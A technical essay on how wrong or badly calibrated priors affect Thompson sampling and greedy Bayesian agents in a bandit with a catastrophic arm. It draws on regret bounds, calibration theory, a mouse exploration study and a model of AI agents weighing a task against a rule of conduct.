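Bubeck and Liu (2013) proved in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling* that, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the prior is correct, Thompson sampling with K arms has an average regret of at most 14√(KT) over T steps. The average is over worlds, weighted by the agent's prior, and the bound holds for any prior. If an agent's wrong prior still gives the true world a probability of p, that world contributes p times its regret to the average, so the agent's regret there is at most 14√(KT)/p.

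Liu and Li found how regret depends on p in the simplest case, with two arms and two candidate models, one of which is true. In the worst problems of this kind, the regret of Thompson sampling is proportional to

- √(T/p) when p is small
- √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1

Making a small p 100 times smaller therefore multiplies the worst-case regret by 10, whereas the bound from the simpler argument grows 100-fold. Liu and Li also constructed problems in which regret is this large, up to a constant factor, so nobody can improve the rates.

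In the bad-prior problem, one arm gives a reward of 1 half the time under both models. The other arm gives that reward slightly more often if the first model is true and slightly less often if the second is. The first model is true, but the agent gives it only a small probability p. As in an overcautious agent's trap bandit, the arm that looks better to the agent provides no evidence about which model is true.

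A rough calculation shows where the square root comes from. Let Δ be the difference in average reward between the arms. The agent tries the informative arm on about a share p of its steps and needs about 1/Δ² tries to notice the difference, which takes about 1/(pΔ²) steps. It loses Δ on each step, so the total loss is about 1/(pΔ). The loss also cannot exceed ΔT, the loss from being wrong for the whole run. The agent soon notices a large difference and loses little from a tiny one, so the worst case lies in between, where the two limits are equal. This occurs at Δ = 1/√(pT) and gives a loss of about √(T/p).

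The constants in these theorems are too loose for practical use. With p = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, an agent that was always wrong in Liu and Li's problem would lose about 354, but their lower bound on the loss is only 4.2. Their upper bound has a constant of at least 1,490, so with p = 0.01 it exceeds the largest possible loss unless the problem runs for more than 220 million steps.

### How the proof works

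The proof uses the property described earlier, that 1 divided by the agent's probability for the true model stays the same on average. If that probability starts at 1%, a fall to 0.1% would raise this quantity from 100 to 1,000. The chance of such a fall is at most one in ten, because otherwise the average would exceed 100.

Liu and Li divide the run into stages. A stage ends when the probability of the truth has either risen by half, for example from 1% to 1.5%, or fallen to a chosen lower limit. Evidence favours the truth on average, which limits how long a stage can last. The probability is unlikely to fall to the lower limit, but if it does, the agent might be wrong for the rest of the run. Setting the limit nearer zero makes such a fall less likely but lets stages last longer. With the best choice of limit, the loss in each stage is of order √(T/p). Later stages start from a higher p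 and have smaller losses, so the total loss has the same order as the loss in the first stage.

This argument requires that no single observation changes the agent's belief too much. Liu and Li assume that, for some number s, no outcome is more than s times as probable under one model as under the other. A conclusive catastrophe breaks this assumption because it cannot happen in a safe world. If safe worlds also had a catastrophe once in 10,000 pulls, s would be 100. The good-prior bound would then apply only to agents that gave the truth a probability of at least 99.99875%. Liu and Li suspect that the dependence on s comes from their method of proof.

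In the trap bandit, the effect of breaking the assumption depends on which world is the true one. In a dangerous world it helps the agent, whose expected loss stays below 960 however small p is. In a safe world, Thompson sampling can lose at most 40/p in total, from the limit calculated earlier, and at most 0.4T in a run of T steps. The smaller of two numbers is never more than the square root of their product, so the loss is at most

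√(40/p × 0.4T) = 4√(T/p)

An overestimate of danger therefore follows Liu and Li's rate even though their theorem does not apply. If the prior probability of safety is 0.01, the two limits meet at 10,000 steps, about when the agent in the earlier calculation began to recover.

Other algorithms may not do better than Thompson sampling. Liu and Li compare it with EXP4, which starts with a weight on each model but does not update by Bayes' rule. EXP4's worst-case guarantee depends on the starting weight in nearly the same way. They conjecture that no algorithm can beat these rates for any range of p, at least with two arms and two models.

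### The distance between the prior and the truth

A guarantee based on p describes one world. Simchowitz and colleagues instead average over all the worlds the agent might face, and measure how far the whole prior is from the true frequencies by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With only two world types, this is the difference between the two probabilities of danger, so a prior of 0.01 is at distance 0.98 from a true frequency of 0.99.

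They compare Thompson sampling using the wrong prior with Thompson sampling using the correct one. Over T steps, the wrong prior costs at most

2T² × total variation distance × B

Here B is the largest difference between the average rewards of two arms in any possible world. The bound does not depend on the number of arms or the shape of the prior. It also extends to problems where actions change the agent's situation, so it covers dangers that end its learning.

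The proof has two steps:

1. Compare the two agents after the same history. An agent using Thompson sampling draws a world from its posterior, so if the two posteriors are close, the agents' chances of choosing each arm are equally close. Adding up these differences over all the steps limits the chance that the two runs ever diverge.
2. Show that evidence does not drive the posteriors far apart on average. At any step, the average distance between them is at most twice the distance between the priors.

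Together, these steps limit the chance of divergence to 2T times the distance between the priors. A run that diverges can lose at most T × B, which adds the second factor of T.

The second step holds only on average, because a particular history can move two beliefs far apart. Suppose again that a safe world also has a catastrophe once in 10,000 pulls. If two agents have priors of 0.1% and 0.2% on danger, a catastrophe on the first pull of the risky arm raises their probabilities to 9.1% and 16.7%, which makes the difference between them 76 times as large. But the first agent gives that catastrophe a probability of only about 1 in 9,100.

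### What the bound says about the trap bandit

In the trap bandit, B is 9.6. For a prior of 0.01 and a true frequency of 0.99, the bound over 100 steps is

2 × 100² × 0.98 × 9.6 = about 188,000

An agent can lose at most 960 in such a run, and the calculated cost of this wrong prior is about 590. The theorem is correct here but provides no information.

The bound falls below 960 only when the distance is less than 1/(2T), which is half a percentage point in a 100-step run. Even then it is very loose. With a true frequency of 1% and a prior of 1.2%, the bound is 384, while the calculated cost is less than 0.1.

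A designer could try to bring the prior within this range by studying earlier worlds, which is the use Simchowitz and colleagues have in mind. By a standard calculation, estimating the frequency of danger to within half a percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 1,500 worlds of known type if 1% are dangerous, and about 38,000 if half are. A run ten times as long needs an estimate ten times as precise, which requires 100 times as many worlds.

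The bound is loose for the trap bandit because it also covers much harder problems. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that for some priors the cost is about T²/2 times the distance, when average rewards lie between 0 and 1. This is a quarter of the upper bound, so any general bound must grow with the square of the run length. Their example needs a long run, far more arms than steps and a very small difference between the priors. The trap bandit has only two arms, and an agent that learns about one also learns about the other.

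### Why the greedy agent is not covered

The theorem covers rules that Simchowitz and colleagues call n-Monte Carlo, meaning that a small change in the posterior changes the probabilities of the rule's actions by at most n times as much. The bound is proportional to n. Thompson sampling has n = 1, and a version that draws k worlds at each step and chooses the arm with the highest average reward in any of them has n = k.

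A greedy agent that calculates exact averages has no such limit. If its prior on danger rises from 3.99% to 4.01%, it crosses the 4% threshold, and the agent goes from being certain to pull the risky arm to being certain to avoid it. A change of 0.0002 in the prior then changes the probability of pulling the risky arm by 1, which would require n to be at least 5,000. Priors closer to the threshold would require a larger n.

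The jump also causes a loss. If 3.99% of worlds are dangerous, a greedy agent with the correct prior tries the risky arm, while one with a prior of 4.01% avoids it for the whole run. By the formula for a 100-step run, the second agent loses about 14 compared with the first. The loss is still about 14 if the two values are 3.9999% and 4.0001%. So no valid bound on this agent's loss can shrink to zero as the two priors get closer.

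A farsighted agent also switches abruptly, at about 6%, but its switch does no such damage. At its threshold, trying the arm and avoiding it are equally good over the whole run, so a small error leads to a choice that is only slightly worse. A short calculation turns this into a general guarantee. Changing the prior by a given distance changes the expected total regret of any fixed plan by at most that distance times T × B. A plan that is best under the wrong prior can therefore cost at most

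2T × total variation distance × B

This limit grows with T instead of T². In the trap bandit, the cost formula gives an even tighter limit, because the error matters only if the threshold lies between the prior and the true frequency. The farsighted agent's loss over 100 steps is at most 649 times the error in its prior. For a prior of 0.01 and a true frequency of 0.99, this limit is 636, and the actual loss is 602.

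*Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data* (Cai, Namkoong and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound that holds for every decision rule, including the greedy one. An agent's actual regret is at most the regret it would have if its model were correct, plus a penalty for the model's error. For the trap bandit, the same argument gives a penalty of 0.98 × 960, or about 941. A greedy agent with a prior of 0.01 expects a regret of about 6, so its actual regret is at most about 947. The calculated value is about 602.5.

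### Whether the effect fades

Evidence should eventually outweigh a wrong prior, as long as the prior doesn't rule out the truth. *Thompson Sampling Algorithm for Stochastic Games* (2026) simulates Thompson sampling in games where the players' actions together determine both their rewards and the situation they face next. Changing the average of the agent's prior, or making its spread ten times as large, had almost no effect on how regret grew. These priors were Gaussian, or bell-shaped, so they gave some probability to every range of values and never came close to ruling out the truth.

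Cai and colleagues give an example where the loss continues at the same rate for the whole run. In a simple version, a safe arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 1/2. A risky arm gives a reward of 1 with probability either 3/4 or 1/4, and the two cases are equally common. The agent wrongly assigns the 3/4 case a probability of only 1/T², where T is the length of the run.

An agent using Thompson sampling tries the risky arm only when it draws the good case. In a 100-step run, its prior on that case is one in 10,000, so its chance of ever trying the arm is at most 1%. It therefore gives up about 0.25 per step in half of all worlds, so its average loss is about 0.125 per step. In a 1,000-step run, the prior is one in a million, the chance of ever trying the arm is at most 0.1%, and the average loss per step is almost the same.

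The two results are consistent because the grain-of-truth argument keeps the prior fixed as the run gets longer. An agent with a fixed prior of one in 10,000 first tries the risky arm after about 10,000 steps on average, and in a much longer run its average loss per step approaches zero. In the example, the prior becomes more extreme as the run gets longer, so the agent never has enough time. The example applies to someone choosing a prior for a run of known length, who needs to compare the size of the error with the number of steps available.

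In the trap bandit, an overcautious agent using Thompson sampling needs a run whose number of steps is roughly 100 times its prior odds of danger to recover. An agent that underestimates danger does not have this problem if it survives the catastrophe. Its total loss stays within the limit of 960 even if its prior on danger is 1/T², so its loss per step shrinks as the run gets longer.

The size of the persistent loss depends on how one measures the error in the prior. Cai and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the true and the assumed probabilities. For K independent arms with rewards between 0 and 1, they show that the regret of Thompson sampling per step is at most

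√(K log K / (2T)) + √(K/2 × divergence)

The first term is the ordinary loss from learning, which shrinks in longer runs. The second is the loss from the wrong prior, which does not depend on T. In their example, the agent loses a constant amount per step even though the divergence grows only with the logarithm of the run length, so a loss that does not shrink is unavoidable in general. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual Thompson Sampling via Generation of Missing Data*, prove a similar bound for agents that see information about each case before they choose, such as a reader's interests before recommending news.

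The Kullback–Leibler divergence penalizes near-certainty much more heavily than total variation does. In the one-risky-arm example, the total variation distance is about 0.5 whether the agent's prior on the good case is one in 10,000 or one in a million, but the divergence rises from about 3.9 to 6.2. The divergence becomes infinite if the agent gives the good case zero probability.

### When no model on the list is true

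All these guarantees assume that the agent's list of models includes the true one. If it doesn't, the agent's long-run behavior depends on which model each action's results support. Dai and colleagues classify the possibilities for Thompson sampling with two models, A and B, that recommend different actions. An action's results support a model if they raise its odds on average, which happens when that model's predictions for the action are closer to the truth than the other model's.

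| Case | Results of the action A recommends | Results of the action B recommends | What the agent does in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform dominance | Support A | Support A | Settles on A |
| Self-confirming | Support A | Support B | Settles on A or B, partly by chance |
| Self-defeating | Support B | Support A | Keeps switching between A and B |

If the models recommend the same action, the agent always takes it, whether or not it is the better one.

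The prior has a permanent effect only in the self-confirming case, where the starting odds influence which model the agent settles on. In the other two cases, the agent's long-run behavior is the same from any starting odds strictly between zero and infinity. But the agent can keep losing reward after its prior has stopped influencing its behavior.

In Dai and colleagues' pricing example of the self-defeating case, a firm misjudges how strongly customers react to price. It believes that demand is either 6 minus half the price or 4 minus half the price. The best price is 6 under the first theory and 4 under the second. True demand is 7.5 minus the price, with some random variation.

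At a price of 6, the first theory predicts sales of 3 and the second predicts 1. Actual sales average 1.5, which supports the second theory and therefore the lower price. At a price of 4, the first theory predicts sales of 4 and the second predicts 2. Actual sales average 3.5, which supports the first theory and therefore the higher price. The firm ends up charging each price half the time. Average revenue is 14 at the lower price and 9 at the higher one, so the firm loses 2.5 per period compared with always charging the lower price.

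This firm underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price. Dai and colleagues show that a firm that overestimates this sensitivity cannot get into such a cycle and eventually settles on one price. They also argue that the classification does not depend on the details of Thompson sampling, as long as the agent always has some chance of taking either action. With more than two models, the agent may permanently discard some and keep switching among the rest. Under mild symmetry conditions, the agent is less likely to keep switching among all the models as their number grows.

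A model that dominates can still lead the agent to the wrong action, because it may predict better than its rival without being accurate enough. Suppose an agent in the trap bandit considers hazard rates of 0.01% and 1%, but the true rate is 0.1%. The risky arm then has an average reward of −0.3, and avoiding it is better by 0.6 per step. The 0.01% model predicts better than the 1% model, but pulling the arm is optimal under the 0.01% model and avoiding it is optimal under the 1% model.

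A catastrophe multiplies the odds of the more dangerous model by 100. But there are on average 999 uneventful pulls for each catastrophe, and together they divide those odds by about 21,000. So the agent becomes more confident in the lower hazard rate even though a catastrophe still occurs about once in 1,000 pulls. This happens whenever the true hazard rate is between 0.04%, above which the arm is not worth pulling, and about 0.22%, above which the evidence favours the more dangerous model.

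Thompson sampling eventually pulls the risky arm almost all the time, from any prior that gives both models some probability. A greedy agent does better if its prior probability for the more dangerous model is well above its threshold of about 3%, because it then avoids the arm and never collects the evidence that would mislead it.

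## Priors wrong on average and priors badly calibrated

An agent that visits many worlds may give them different priors, because clues such as a warning label on the machine can make some look more dangerous than others. Its priors are wrong on average if their mean differs from the true frequency of danger. Priors with the right mean can still be badly calibrated. This is the case if, for example, more or fewer than 5% of the worlds given a 5% probability of danger are dangerous. An agent is also badly calibrated if it holds an estimate more or less firmly than its evidence warrants.

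### Levels of calibration

The usual example of calibration is a weather forecaster. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) defines forecasters as well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and the same holds for every other probability they use.

Medical researchers apply the idea to models that predict a patient's risk. Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) distinguish four levels of calibration in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*. The last column shows what each level means in the trap bandit.

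| Level | Requirement | In the trap bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average predicted risk equals the overall rate of the event | The average prior equals the share of worlds that are dangerous |
| Weak | Predictions are not generally too high or too low, nor too extreme or too moderate | The same, for priors |
| Moderate | Among patients with the same predicted risk, the event rate equals that risk | Of the worlds given a prior of 5%, 5% are dangerous |
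| Strong | The event rate equals the predicted risk for every combination of patient characteristics | The same, for every combination of clues |

Each level in the table includes the ones above it, so priors that are wrong on average fail at every level and are, strictly speaking, badly calibrated too. The distinction is useful for priors that have the right mean but fail the moderate level.

An agent can be moderately calibrated without using all its clues. Suppose that half of all worlds have a green label and half have a red one, and that 1% of the green worlds and 9% of the red worlds are dangerous. An agent that ignores the labels and gives every world a prior of 5% is moderately calibrated. In a single choice it avoids the risky arm in every world, because 5% is above the 4% threshold. If it read the labels, it would pull the risky arm in the green worlds and gain 0.3 per pull there.

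Van Calster and colleagues prove that decisions based on a moderately calibrated model are never worse overall than treating every patient or treating none. In the trap bandit, these two policies correspond to always avoiding the risky arm and always pulling it. If the agent's priors are moderately calibrated, the frequency of danger among worlds that share a prior equals that prior, so the agent makes the best choice for that set. Taking the same action in every world cannot do better than taking the best action in each set.

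Strong calibration would require priors of 1% and 9%. Van Calster and colleagues consider strong calibration unrealistic for medical models, because the model would have to be right about every combination of characteristics. To check even moderate calibration, they suggest using data from at least 200 patients who have the event and 200 who do not. If 1% of worlds are dangerous, finding 200 dangerous ones means examining about 20,000.

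### Can the prior for one world be calibrated?

An agent in a single run faces one world, which is either dangerous or safe. A 5% prior on danger matches neither possibility, so asking whether it is calibrated may seem meaningless. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) points out that nobody can directly measure the probability of an event that happens only once, because there are no repetitions to average. *The calibration question* (1984) goes further and argues that long-run frequencies are irrelevant to judging the probability of any particular event.

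The usual reply is to judge the prior across a class of cases. In the trap bandit, the class consists of all the worlds that the same random draw could produce. The class is rarely so clear in real cases. Dawid's *On Individual Risk* (2014) gives the example of Karl, a student about to take a statistics exam. His risk of failing might be his failure rate in other exams, or the failure rate of other students in statistics. The two rates will usually differ, and neither uses all the information.

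Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) argues that people who read a calibrated score as an individual's probability often just assume they have chosen the right group.

Dawid later suggested starting from the individual probabilities instead and testing them against outcomes in many subsets of cases. Suppose it rains every second day and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance. The forecasts are moderately calibrated but fail on odd-numbered days, when it either always rains or never does. A stricter test can use any subset the forecaster could have picked out in advance from the available information. If two sets of forecasts use the same information and both pass all such tests, they must become almost identical in the long run.

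Group outcomes can therefore nearly determine individual probabilities, but only over a long series. A forecaster could change any finite number of forecasts and still pass these tests, so they cannot show that the prior for one particular world is wrong. The right prior also depends on the agent's information. For the worlds with labels, it is 5% for an agent that cannot see the labels, 1% or 9% for one that can, and 0% or 100% for one that knows everything. Calibration can judge only a method of assigning priors. *The calibration question* similarly treats calibration as a property of a person's whole body of opinion.

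### Why the agent cannot see its own error

Dawid proved in 1982 that a coherent Bayesian forecaster, one whose beliefs obey the laws of probability, is certain that it will be well calibrated in the long run if it learns each outcome before making the next forecast. An agent with a fixed prior of 1% for every new world would still expect 1% of future worlds to be dangerous after finding that 990 of the first 1,000 were.

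This result made Dawid less confident in coherence as a universal standard, since real forecasters are often badly calibrated and know it. He proposed that people treat their own probabilities as tentatively as they would a forecasting system, and replace them when they fail, even though doing so is incoherent. He left open whether some coherent prior might correct itself whatever happened, and Oakes (1985) later showed that none can.

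An agent that avoids the risky arm never finds out which of its worlds were dangerous. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, studied forecasters who get no such feedback and regard the order of events as irrelevant. These forecasters expect to be well calibrated only if they also regard the events as independent. An agent with a fixed prior regards worlds as independent, so it expects its priors to be accurate. If an agent is instead unsure of the true frequency of dangerous worlds, finding one would make it expect more of them, so it doesn't regard worlds as independent and can allow for the possibility that all its priors are too low or too high.

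### Which error causes a loss

The table gives calculated losses from a single choice for two equally common groups of worlds that the agent can tell apart. By the earlier formula, an agent whose prior for a group is on the wrong side of the 0.04 threshold loses 10 times the difference between the group's true frequency and 0.04.

| True frequencies | Priors | Mean of the priors | Agent's choice | Average loss per pull |
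|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 7% | 1% and 11% | 6% (right) | Pulls the risky arm in the 5% group only | 0.05 |
| 5% and 7% | 10% and 12% | 11% (too high) | Avoids it in both groups | 0 |
| 1% and 3% | 6% and 8% | 7% (too high) | Avoids it in both groups | 0.2 |
| 1% and 3% | 0.5% and 3.5% | 2% (right) | Pulls it in both groups | 0 |

When the true frequencies are 5% and 7%, the agent should avoid the risky arm everywhere. It does so with priors of 10% and 12%, even though their mean is nearly twice the true mean. Priors of 1% and 11% have the correct mean, but with them the agent loses 0.1 per pull in half of its worlds, and its overestimate in the other half does not offset that loss.

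When the true frequencies are 1% and 3%, the agent should pull the risky arm everywhere. With priors of 6% and 8%, it does not, and it loses 0.3 per pull in one group and 0.1 in the other. Priors of 0.5% and 3.5% are also wrong for both groups but cause no loss. Knowing whether the priors have the right mean is therefore not enough to tell whether they will cause a loss.

*Calibration of risk prediction models* (Van Calster and Vickers, 2015) found the same two dangerous combinations in simulated medical data. It called a model harmful if using it was worse than giving every patient the same treatment decision. Models were sometimes harmful when they underestimated risk and the threshold was below the overall event rate, as with the priors of 1% and 11%, or when they overestimated risk and the threshold was above the event rate, as with the priors of 6% and 8%. Predictions that were too extreme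 could be harmful in either way, but predictions that were too close to the average never were.

Van Calster and Vickers measured results by net benefit, which in the trap bandit's terms is

net benefit = share of worlds rightly avoided − share wrongly avoided × odds of the threshold

A 4% threshold corresponds to odds of 1 to 24, so rightly avoiding one dangerous world makes up for wrongly avoiding 24 safe ones. This matches the ratio of the losses per pull, 9.6 to 0.4.

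Miscalibration always reduced net benefit in their simulations, unlike the harmless errors in the table. Their models gave patients a continuous range of risks, so an error near the threshold moved some patients across it. With only two groups of worlds, there may be no group close enough to the threshold for an error to move it across.

One of their real examples is a model for deciding on surgery after chemotherapy for testicular cancer. It estimates the probability that the remaining tissue is benign, in which case surgery has no benefit. They built it from data on 150 patients in Norway, 52% of whom had benign tissue, and tested it on 315 patients in Indiana, 27% of whom did. The estimates were too extreme for the Indiana patients. At thresholds up to 15%, the model did worse than assuming that everyone's tissue was benign, and between 65% and 90% it did worse than assuming that nobody's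 was. Recalibrating the estimates removed both problems.

A different threshold can reverse which priors are harmful. For a farsighted agent with 100 steps, the threshold is about 6.2%, so the agent should try the risky arm where the true frequency is 5% and avoid it where the frequency is 7%. The priors of 1% and 11% now lead to the right choice in both groups. With priors of 10% and 12%, the agent avoids the arm in both groups, and its calculated loss in the 5% group is about 7.6 per run.

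### When the spread of a prior matters

An agent could have a distribution over the frequency of danger instead of a point prior. It might think, for example, that either 1% or 11% of worlds are dangerous and that the two are equally likely. Its probability that the present world is dangerous is then the mean, 6%.

In a single world that is either dangerous or not, only this mean matters. The payouts depend on whether this world is dangerous and not on how many others are, so the agent updates and acts exactly like one with a point prior of 6% at every step. *On Individual Risk* makes a similar point about bets. If someone thinks every long-run proportion of red balls from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the fair odds for the first draw are still even. Aryal and colleagues gave their Bayesian agents only point priors, so their experiment does not test the effect of spread.

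Spread matters when the agent carries what it learns from one world to another. A convenient way to represent it is the beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), which works like a memory of a events in a + b earlier cases. After k events in n new cases, the estimate is

estimate = (a + k) / (a + b + n)

Beta(1, 99) and Beta(0.1, 9.9) both have a mean of 1%, but the first carries as much weight as 100 observations and the second only as much as 10.

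Suppose 99% of worlds are dangerous and a greedy agent goes through them one after another, taking 100 steps in each. With a point prior of 1%, it keeps losing about 602 per world. With Beta(1, 99) as its prior for the frequency of danger, its estimate passes 4% after four catastrophes, which takes about six worlds on average, and it loses about 3,800 in total. With Beta(0.1, 9.9), the first catastrophe raises the estimate to about 10%, so the agent loses about 960 in total. These calculations assume that the agent counts a world without a catastrophe as safe.

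### An unknown hazard rate

Spread also matters within a single world if the agent doesn't know the hazard rate. Suppose it knows that the higher-reward arm sometimes yields −1000, but not how often. The arm is worth pulling if its hazard rate is below 0.4/1000, or 0.04%. The table shows calculated values for three priors for the hazard rate, all with a mean of 1%.

| Prior for the hazard rate | Estimate at the start | Estimate after 100 safe exposures | Predicted chance of 100 safe exposures | Safe exposures needed to reach 0.04% |
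|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 1% | 1% | 1% | 37% | Never reaches it |
| Beta(1, 99) | 1% | 0.5% | 50% | 2,400 |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 1% | 0.09% | 78% | 240 |

With each prior, a greedy agent starts by avoiding the arm, because it expects to lose 9.6 by pulling it. It can then observe safe exposures only when someone else pulls the arm.

The estimates move apart because the same evidence changes each prior by a different amount. Beta(0.1, 9.9) puts about 60% of its probability on hazard rates below 0.04% and spreads the rest over much larger rates. A series of safe exposures soon makes those larger rates unlikely. Beta(1, 99) puts only about 4% on rates below 0.04%. Under the fixed prior, the estimate stays the same whatever the evidence.

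An outside observer has to watch repeated pulls of the same arm to tell which prior is right. One pull of each of many arms isn't enough, because all three priors predict that 1% of those pulls will end in a catastrophe. For the same reason, the method Simchowitz and colleagues use to estimate a beta prior needs at least two pulls of the same arm in each world. With 100 pulls of each arm, the priors are easy to tell apart, because they predict that 37%, 50% or 78% of the arms will show no catastrophe.

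A farsighted agent's first choice may depend on the spread of its prior. By calculation, an agent with a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior would choose to try the arm in a run longer than about 1,500 steps, because under its prior the arm has a good chance of being nearly harmless. An agent with the hazard rate fixed at 1% would never try it.

### Too much and too little confidence

An agent whose first estimate is wrong does worse if it is too confident, because it learns too slowly. If the arm in the example is harmless and the agent can watch one pull per step, an agent with a Beta(1, 99) prior gives up about 960 in reward before it starts pulling the arm, while an agent with a Beta(0.1, 9.9) prior gives up about 96.

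The same happens to an agent that underestimates the danger. Suppose the true hazard rate is 1%, but two agents expect 0.01% and so start pulling the arm. One has the firm prior Beta(1, 9999), so it stops only after four catastrophes and loses about 3,840 on average. The other has the weaker prior Beta(0.01, 99.99), so it stops after the first catastrophe and loses about 960.

Too little confidence harms an agent whose first estimate is right, because a little luck can move that estimate far from the true rate. If the hazard rate is 1%, the agent with Beta(0.1, 9.9) has a 9% chance of seeing 240 safe exposures in a row, which is enough to make it start pulling a very dangerous arm. The agent with Beta(1, 99) would need to see 2,400 in a row, and the chance of that is less than one in ten billion.

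Bad luck can also mislead an agent that holds its estimate loosely. If the true hazard rate is 0.01%, the arm is worth 0.3 more per pull than the other arm. The agent with Beta(0.01, 99.99) has about a 10% chance of a catastrophe in its first 1,000 pulls, and if one happens, it gives up the better arm, whereas the agent with Beta(1, 9999) would keep pulling it. The right amount of confidence depends on how much hazard rates actually vary from arm to arm.

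### Brave and timid mice

In *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, Shen, Dayan and Langdon (2025) used priors of this kind to explain differences between animals. They analysed an experiment by Akiti and colleagues in which 26 mice explored a familiar arena with a new object near one corner. The object was harmless and there was no predator.

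All the mice first approached the object cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Twelve "brave" mice later switched to confident approaches, with their tails exposed, and after a while visited less often. Five "intermediate" mice also became confident but kept up their visits. Nine "timid" mice never made a confident approach during the experiment.

In the model, a mouse balances what it might gain from exploring against the chance that a predator will detect it. It assumes that this chance rises with each moment it spends at the object. Each increase has a beta prior with its own mean and spread. Each uneventful visit lowers the mouse's estimate of the hazard, which makes a longer visit seem worthwhile, and a longer visit provides evidence about later moments.

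A flexible prior with a low hazard for long visits fit the brave mice. After ten visits, one brave mouse's estimate of the hazard was close to zero. A high, inflexible prior fit the timid mice. They made only short visits, so they got little evidence about longer ones, and after ten visits a typical timid mouse's estimate had hardly changed. The timid mice lost interest in the object while they were still afraid of it.

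Timid and brave mice differed mainly in how much hazard they expected later in a visit and how firmly they expected it. Their priors for the start of a visit were much closer, with an average hazard of 0.28 for timid mice and 0.22 for brave ones.

This resembles the lock-in of an overcautious greedy agent, but it isn't necessarily permanent. In the model, interest in the object slowly returns, so even timid mice keep making short visits and collecting evidence that it is safe. Shen and colleagues predict that these mice would eventually approach with confidence, though it might take a very long time. The experiment was too short to test this.

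The fitted priors are also only one possible explanation. The model includes risk aversion, which makes a mouse plan for the average of its worst outcomes instead of the average of all of them. Shen and colleagues could not separate risk aversion from pessimism, because a mouse with a high estimate of the hazard and little risk aversion behaves much like one with a lower estimate and more risk aversion. They could explain the behavior equally well by varying only the priors, with no risk aversion, but varying only the risk aversion could not reproduce the different patterns of long and short visits.

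Pessimism should disappear once a mouse has enough evidence, while risk aversion should continue to affect its choices. Shen and colleagues suggest that a suitable series of environments might distinguish the two explanations.

### Learning the mean without the spread

Simchowitz and colleagues tested what an agent gains by learning more than the mean of its prior. In their simulation, an agent faced a long series of bandit problems, each with six arms and only ten steps. The arms' average rewards varied from problem to problem. Arms 1 to 3 tended to be good or bad together, and so did arms 4 to 6.

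They compared four versions of Thompson sampling:

- One had the correct prior.
- One kept a wrong prior, with a mean of zero for every arm and no connections between arms.
- One learned the means from earlier problems but kept the wrong assumptions about how the arms varied.
- One learned both the means and the covariance, which describes how much each arm varies and how the arms vary together.

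Both learning versions soon did better than the one that kept the wrong prior. But the version that learned only the means levelled off well below the version that also learned the covariance. After 5,000 problems of exploration, the version that learned both was competitive with the agent that had the correct prior, not counting the reward it lost while exploring.

The result shows that an agent can lose a lot of reward even when its prior has the right mean. It does not isolate the effect of spread, because the covariance also includes the correlations between arms, which let an agent learn about three arms by pulling one. The simulation also contains no catastrophes.

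Learning the covariance also takes much more data. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a bound in which the number of earlier problems needed grows with the fourth power of the number of arms, or with the square if the covariance is already known. Under that bound, doubling the number of arms multiplies the requirement by 16 instead of 4.

### How the cost grows with the strength of the prior

*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much a firmly held prior helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. In the paper's model, many copies of an AI agent face the same choice between completing a task and following a rule of conduct. The environment rewards one of the two, and only the copies that chose it reproduce. Each copy chooses the task with a probability equal to its current estimate of how often the environment rewards the task in that situation.

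The estimate starts from a Beta(1, β) prior. A larger β means a stronger belief that the agent should always follow the rule. The table shows what happens if this belief is right and what happens if the environment in fact rewards the task 5% of the time. Regret here means the population's lost long-run growth, on a logarithmic scale.

| β | Expected violations in 139 exposures if the rule has no exceptions | Regret after 100 exposures if 5% of cases are exceptions |
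|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.52 | 0.005 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 0.014 | 0.18 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00014 | 0.41 |
| Infinite (a strict ban) | 0 | All copies die at the first exception |

A regret of 0.18 means that each exposure multiplies the population by a factor about 16% smaller than it could be. For any finite β, regret eventually falls to zero as the agent learns, but this can be slow. With β = 10,000, regret starts at 0.26 and is still 0.075 after 1,000 exposures.

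These priors differ in mean as well as strength, since raising β from 1 to 10,000 lowers the starting estimate from 50% to 0.01%. With the mean fixed at 1%, regret after 100 exposures is about 0.01 for Beta(1, 99) and about 0.04 for Beta(100, 9900), which is 100 times as strong.

Brennan and colleagues also tested a prior that gives 99% probability to the rule having no exceptions and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over all other frequencies. If the rule has no exceptions, this prior leads to only 0.010 expected violations. If 5% of cases are exceptions, its regret after 100 exposures is 0.007. The first exception rules out the no-exceptions hypothesis, so the agent learns from then on as if it had started with an even spread.

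That flexibility helps only if some copies survive the first exception. The regret figures are for an unlimited population, in which a few copies always choose the task, but a population of 100 copies may include none that do. If 5% of cases are exceptions, the 100 copies have a 4% chance of lasting 139 exposures with this prior, compared with 92% if they start with an even spread.

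## Choosing a prior or a decision rule when the probability of danger is unknown

A designer who has to give an agent a prior often has no reliable estimate of the probability of danger. The exact probability may not matter, because an agent that acts on expected reward changes its choice only when the probability crosses a decision threshold. Checking whether the plausible probabilities fall on both sides of that threshold is therefore worth doing before anything more elaborate.

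### Testing a range of priors

Berger (1994), in *An Overview of Robust Bayesian Analysis*, defines the field as the study of how sensitive Bayesian answers are to uncertain inputs. In *Bayesian robustness with shape-constrained priors and mixture priors*, Bose describes the usual method as replacing the single prior with a class of defensible priors and working out the answer for each. If the answers differ little, the conclusion is robust.

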